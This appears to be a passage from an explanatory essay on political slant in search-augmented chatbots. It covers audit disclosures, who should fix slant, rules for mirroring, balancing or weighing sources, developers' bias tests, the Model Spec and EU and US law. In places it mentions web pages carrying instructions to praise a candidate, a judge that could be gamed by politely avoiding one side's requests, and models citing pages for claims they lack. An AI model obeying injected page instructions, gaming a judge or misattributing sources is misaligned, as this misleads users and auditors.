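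- the score and refusal rate in every condition, including the conditions that didn't support the conclusion
- the number of questions and topics, the margin for each part, and what that margin covers
- whether the model's queries count as the model's behavior or as retrieval, with the result under both rules
- the tests and bounds that the auditor chose in advance, and any later changes
- who selected and paid the auditor, and what access the company refused

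The item on margins matters because the 95% intervals in two reports can cover different sources of uncertainty. One may cover only the variation between repeated answers to the same questions, while the other also covers the choice of questions. Messing recommends treating intervals based only on reruns as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

Staufer and colleagues also ask auditors to state what would make their findings obsolete. In the invented audit, the sensitivity and the model's own slant should hold until the company changes the model or its instructions. The −0.09 from the index and ranking could change within days as new pages appear. Another auditor can recalculate the sensitivity at any time using the saved pages, then rerun the neutral queries to update the −0.09.

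## Who should correct the bias

The invented audit traced −0.225 of the chatbot's slant to its documents and −0.125 to fine-tuning, but these figures don't determine who should correct it. Sometimes the only company able to remove a slant may be one that had no part in creating it.

### What each party can change

| Cause of the slant | Who can act | What they can do | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
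| Pretraining or fine-tuning | Model developer | Change the training data and retrain | Answers change in every product that adopts the new version, including products without search |
| The model's queries | Model developer, and partly the deployer | Train or instruct the model to search for both sides | More searches make answers slower and more expensive |
| Index and ranking | Search provider | Change how pages rank | Results also change for people who never use the chatbot |
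| System prompt or list of allowed sites | Deployer | Rewrite the prompt, change the list or add documents | A short list leaves out relevant pages, and a new prompt can change the model's sensitivity |
| Few pages from one side | Publishers | Publish more, or let crawlers in | Readers may get the answer from the chatbot and never visit the site |

One company may fill several of these roles. Google, for example, develops models, ranks web pages and presents AI Overviews. A small business that pays to use a model and buys search results controls only its own prompt and settings.

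Deployers can act fastest, but they may change the wrong thing. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the American think tank Brookings, tested seven chatbots with two political quizzes. One was the social network Truth Social's chatbot, Truth Search, which relies on the AI search engine Perplexity. Truth Search cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet both quizzes placed it on the left.

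Many of the pages Truth Search cited had little to do with the questions. When the researchers asked about public funding for independent broadcasters, it cited one article on public broadcasting, and its other sources covered education, Donald Trump at the United Nations, the House committee on January 6 and the Chinese Communist Party. Such pages are closer to placebo documents than to conservative arguments. The results look like those of a model with low sensitivity, but the quizzes can't show how Truth Search would respond to a relevant conservative article.

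Developers can move a model much further, though not always reliably. Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question, which Brookings attributes to fine-tuning. But it changed its answer to 42.5% of the questions when the researchers repeated them, and it sometimes garbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". The fine-tuning may have caused this, or Gab may have started with a weak model. xAI's Grok had moved to the right on one quiz since an earlier test, but a second quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". A developer who retrains a model to fix its answers on one test therefore needs to check it on another.

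A search provider has the least reason to correct for the slant in someone else's model. If Bing promoted conservative pages to offset a left-leaning chatbot, everyone who used Bing directly would get slanted results.

### Three principles and two hard cases

Responsibility could fall on whoever caused the slant, whoever can fix it at the lowest cost, or whoever presents the answer to the public. Holding the cause responsible gives developers a reason to avoid slant in the first place. The second approach follows the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that accident law should place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider". The argument for the presenter is that users deal with no one else and only the presenter sees the finished answers.

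These principles conflict when a deployer biases its retriever to offset a slanted model. In the political test by Kim and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B reached zero slant when about 70% of its documents were conservative. Meta trained the model, so under the first principle Meta should correct the slant. But the deployer can make the cheapest fix, because tuning a small retriever costs far less than retraining a model with 8 billion weights.

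That fix can become expensive later. Suppose the deployer upgrades to Llama 405B and keeps the same retriever. On the line calculated earlier for that model, the slant of the answers would be:

1.00 × (0.40 − 0.04) = +0.36

The product would go from balanced to clearly right-leaning without anyone intending it. Something similar would happen if Meta removed the slant from a new version of the smaller model. The correction also balances answers only on average, so it may push them to the right on topics where the model never leaned left. A user who opened the sources would find that about seven in ten were conservative, which looks like the slant the deployer was trying to avoid.

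The cheapest fix also depends on whose costs are counted. Tuning one retriever is cheaper than retraining the model, but if hundreds of deployers each have to tune one and retest after every update, Meta could probably fix the model for less. The developer remains responsible for the model, but a biased retriever is a reasonable temporary repair if the deployer discloses it and measures the slant again whenever the model changes.

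When a chatbot faithfully summarizes one-sided sources, the slant may be nobody's fault. If eight of ten pages favor a higher minimum wage, the publishers of those eight caused the slant but did nothing wrong, and nobody can oblige their opponents to write more. The easiest remedy is for the chatbot to search again for the missing side, or to add a sentence telling the user that most of the pages it found favor an increase.

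Whether a chatbot should correct slant in its retrieved sources depends on the question. An employee who asks a trade union's chatbot for the union's position on the minimum wage wants a summary of the union's documents, so there is nothing to correct. Someone who asks a general search chatbot whether to support an increase will probably assume that it has looked at both sides. The organization offering the chatbot knows which kind of product it is, so it is best placed to decide.

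It therefore makes sense to require the presenter to measure and disclose slant, but not to make every repair, since a small deployer can't retrain the model or inspect an outside search engine's ranking. If regulators or customers expect deployers to take responsibility for slant, developers will have to give deployers the search queries, the retrieved pages and the results of tests without search.

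### Publishers and the pages left open

Publishers control what a retriever can find, and Miyazaki and Hall suggest that when newspapers restrict crawlers, party websites take their place among the retrieved sources. This could happen even if no publisher had a political motive, because parties want their pages to reach as many people as possible, while newspapers need readers to pay or see advertisements.

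The evidence that search slants answers is weaker, because most of the models with usable results in the Japanese study leaned towards the Communist Party about as much with search off as with it on.

An AI company could test whether newspaper articles change the model's recommendations before asking publishers to change anything. It could license a few hundred articles, put them in the context alongside the party pages, and measure how much the recommendations change. A large change would mean that the missing articles matter and would give both sides a basis for setting a price. If the recommendations barely changed, the company would need to look for the bias in the model.

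If publishers were asked to open their sites for free, they would lose out while others got most of the benefit. Brookings cites research showing that people are less likely to click on links when a search produces an AI summary. A newspaper that let crawlers in could improve the answers but lose readers. The cheapest fix for society may therefore be one that the AI company has to pay for.

Publishers can also help without making everything they publish free to read. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited the Pravda network mostly on obscure questions, so one free fact-check of a neglected claim may help more than many more articles on a well-covered one.

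### Mirroring, balancing or weighing the sources

A system needs to correct for one-sided sources only if its answer should do something other than reflect them. It can mirror its sources by giving each side the same share of the answer as it has in the sources. It can also balance them by giving each side equal space, or weigh them by giving more space to more reliable sources.

The choice can matter more than any change a developer makes to the model. Suppose five of the eight pages in favor of a higher minimum wage are copies of one news agency report, and both pages against it present original research.

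| Rule | For | Against | Slant of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror every page | 8 | 2 | −0.60 |
| Mirror, counting copies once | 4 | 2 | −0.33 |
| Balance | equal | equal | 0 |
| Weigh, with research counting three times as much | 4 | 6 | +0.20 |

The best argument for mirroring is that readers can check the summary against the retrieved pages. The company also doesn't have to decide who is right. Someone who asks what a case file contains, or how newspapers covered an event, wants a summary that mirrors the sources. On the open web, though, mirroring favors whoever publishes the most, including networks that copy the same story across dozens of sites. Tests by Triedman and Shmatikov also showed that models don't mirror reliably.

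Balancing makes most sense for disputes about values, which neither the number nor the quality of retrieved pages can settle. People also seem to want it. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall gave 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

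When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people rated the answers less biased and higher in quality, and trusted them more. Dai and colleagues found that instructions to be fair moved citations further left, but they counted which outlets the models cited, while the raters in this study judged the text. Both findings can be true, because a prompt could easily make an answer sound more balanced without changing which sources the model tends to cite.

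Perceived balance is also a limited goal. Hall told Harrison that people may see a wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as biased. He also accepts that neutral answers can reinforce the status quo. For example, an answer on the death penalty that gives both sides and concludes that the states disagree offers no reason to change any state's law. Giving such answers seems acceptable for a chatbot used by millions of people with different politics, but the choice still has political effects.

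The case for weighing sources by reliability is strongest on factual questions, such as whether a vaccine works, where counting the pages on each side can misinform the reader as badly as giving both sides equal space. But it is hard to settle who should decide which sources are reliable. Song and colleagues found that models may use an outlet's name as a shortcut for judging reliability, so it is safer to weigh the evidence in a page, such as any original data it reports, than its publisher's reputation.

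Most policy questions call for more than one of these rules. How many jobs a $10.10 minimum wage would eliminate is a factual question, so an answer should weigh the studies and report their uncertainty. Whether the reduction in poverty is worth those losses is a question of values, so the answer should present both views. An auditor who expects the whole answer to give both sides equal weight would penalize an accurate account of the studies.

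Some researchers doubt that any rule can make a model fully neutral. Brookings summarizes a 2025 study from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which suggests approximating neutrality by refusing political questions, presenting all reasonable viewpoints or labeling slanted answers. Refusing is the least useful option for a search product, since the user may open the first link instead. A label works well for one-sided results because the summary stays faithful to the pages and the reader learns what is missing.

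### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on October 29, 2026, describes how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version keeps a strong default of approaching questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. The shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel measured when an asker merely claimed to be a conservative Republican seem to go against this default.

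The default leaves deployers free to build a chatbot with a political slant. That is defensible if users know about it, but an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that users may not see the developer's instructions or share the developer's goals. A user could easily mistake a slant that the deployer requested for the model's own view. In that case, all three principles imply that the deployer should correct the slant, because it caused the slant, can remove it most easily and presents the answer.

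The 2025 version's clearest guidance on retrieved content is about commands. It gives the outputs of tools, such as a web browser, "no authority", so the model should ignore any instructions in them unless someone with authority has told it otherwise. If a web page contains an instruction to praise a candidate, the model should therefore not follow it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two versions and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. The new version also lists manipulation by third parties as a category of risk.

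A rule against following instructions in retrieved pages offers little protection against slant. If a model retrieves eight pages that argue for a higher minimum wage and none contains an instruction, it can follow the rule and still write a one-sided answer, because those pages supply the only arguments it reads.

The 2026 version has a new section on context that comes closer to the problem. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the section covers files and tool results as well as memories. Under this section, the model should not use information merely because it is available, and should weigh its usefulness against risks such as being out of date. The model should also answer fully and accurately when asked how it used its context.

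That last requirement would help auditors if models could meet it, because a user could ask which pages had changed the answer and get a reliable reply. But research on tracing answers suggests that models often can't give one, since they cite pages for claims those pages don't contain. OpenAI also concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The Spec is a useful standard for judging an audit's results, but auditors still have to test what the models do.

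### What the developers' own tests cover

OpenAI's published test of political bias leaves out web search, so it can't show whether ChatGPT meets that standard when it answers from retrieved pages. The test uses five versions of a question on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity the most. With search on, charged wording could also change which pages the model retrieves, as it did for the retrievers that Tang and colleagues tested. The published scores may therefore understate how much a question's wording affects the answers people get.

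OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. A rate among political answers, reported separately for those with and without a search, would be much more informative.

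Anthropic tests Claude with pairs of prompts that approach a topic from opposite political sides. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic aims for Claude to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (Axios, 2025) notes that the score also reflects how often a model refuses, and that Anthropic accepts there is no agreed definition of political bias.

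When search is on, the retriever could cause part of the difference between the two answers in a pair. Anyone comparing Anthropic's scores with OpenAI's should first confirm that both companies tested without search.

The choice of judge matters too. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts in place of Claude. The two judges disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A model could score well with such a judge by politely avoiding one side's requests.

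For the 2026 midterms, Anthropic also tested search directly, using more than 600 prompts to check whether election questions triggered a web search. The test is useful because a model that doesn't search may give outdated answers about candidates. But it measures only whether Claude searches, and a model could search every time and still give a slanted summary of what it found.

Brookings criticizes both companies' tests for a lack of transparency and calls for a shared standard that outsiders can apply. The standard would be more useful if it required scores with search off, with saved documents and with live search. The companies could run all three tests far more easily than an outside auditor, and deployers could compare the scores to see which slant comes with the model and which they could change themselves.

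### Legal duties and liability

European law treats the model and the product separately. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply general-purpose models to document them, give information to businesses that build on them and publish a summary of the training content. Suppliers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties don't require political neutrality. They could help an auditor trace a slant to pretraining, but they apply to the model and not to the pages that a search returns.

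The Digital Services Act applies to the service that people use. Its strictest duties, which ChatGPT must meet from January 2027, include assessing and reducing systemic risks such as harm to elections and civic debate. These risks can come from content or from the systems that select and present it, so OpenAI could not avoid this duty by showing that a slant came from retrieved pages. But an ordinary slant in answers about the minimum wage may not be serious enough to count as a systemic risk.

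In the United States, a 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covers only the models that federal agencies buy. It calls for them to be "truth-seeking" and to show "ideological neutrality". Brookings objects that the order promotes conservative views in the name of neutrality, because it defines ideological bias broadly enough to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

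The order's neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. That test depends on intent and includes nothing about where the material came from. A developer who deliberately tuned a retriever to favor one party would arguably fail it, while one whose search engine returned slanted pages by accident would probably pass. Agencies that want balanced answers should therefore test a model with the search tool and documents their staff will use, because a model that looks neutral with search off may give slanted answers with it on.

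Liability for false statements can depend much more on whether the words came from the model or a retrieved source. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. A chatbot that quotes a defamatory web page has a stronger case for that protection than one that adds a false accusation from parametric memory. A summary falls in between because the page supplied the claim but the model chose the words. The provenance tests described earlier could matter in such a case, but their error rates would make them weak evidence about any single sentence.

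Defamation law does little about slant, however, because a slanted answer can be entirely accurate. An AI summary that reports the poverty estimate but leaves out the job losses makes no false statement about anyone, so a small business owner who thinks it unfair would have no defamation claim against the company that published it.
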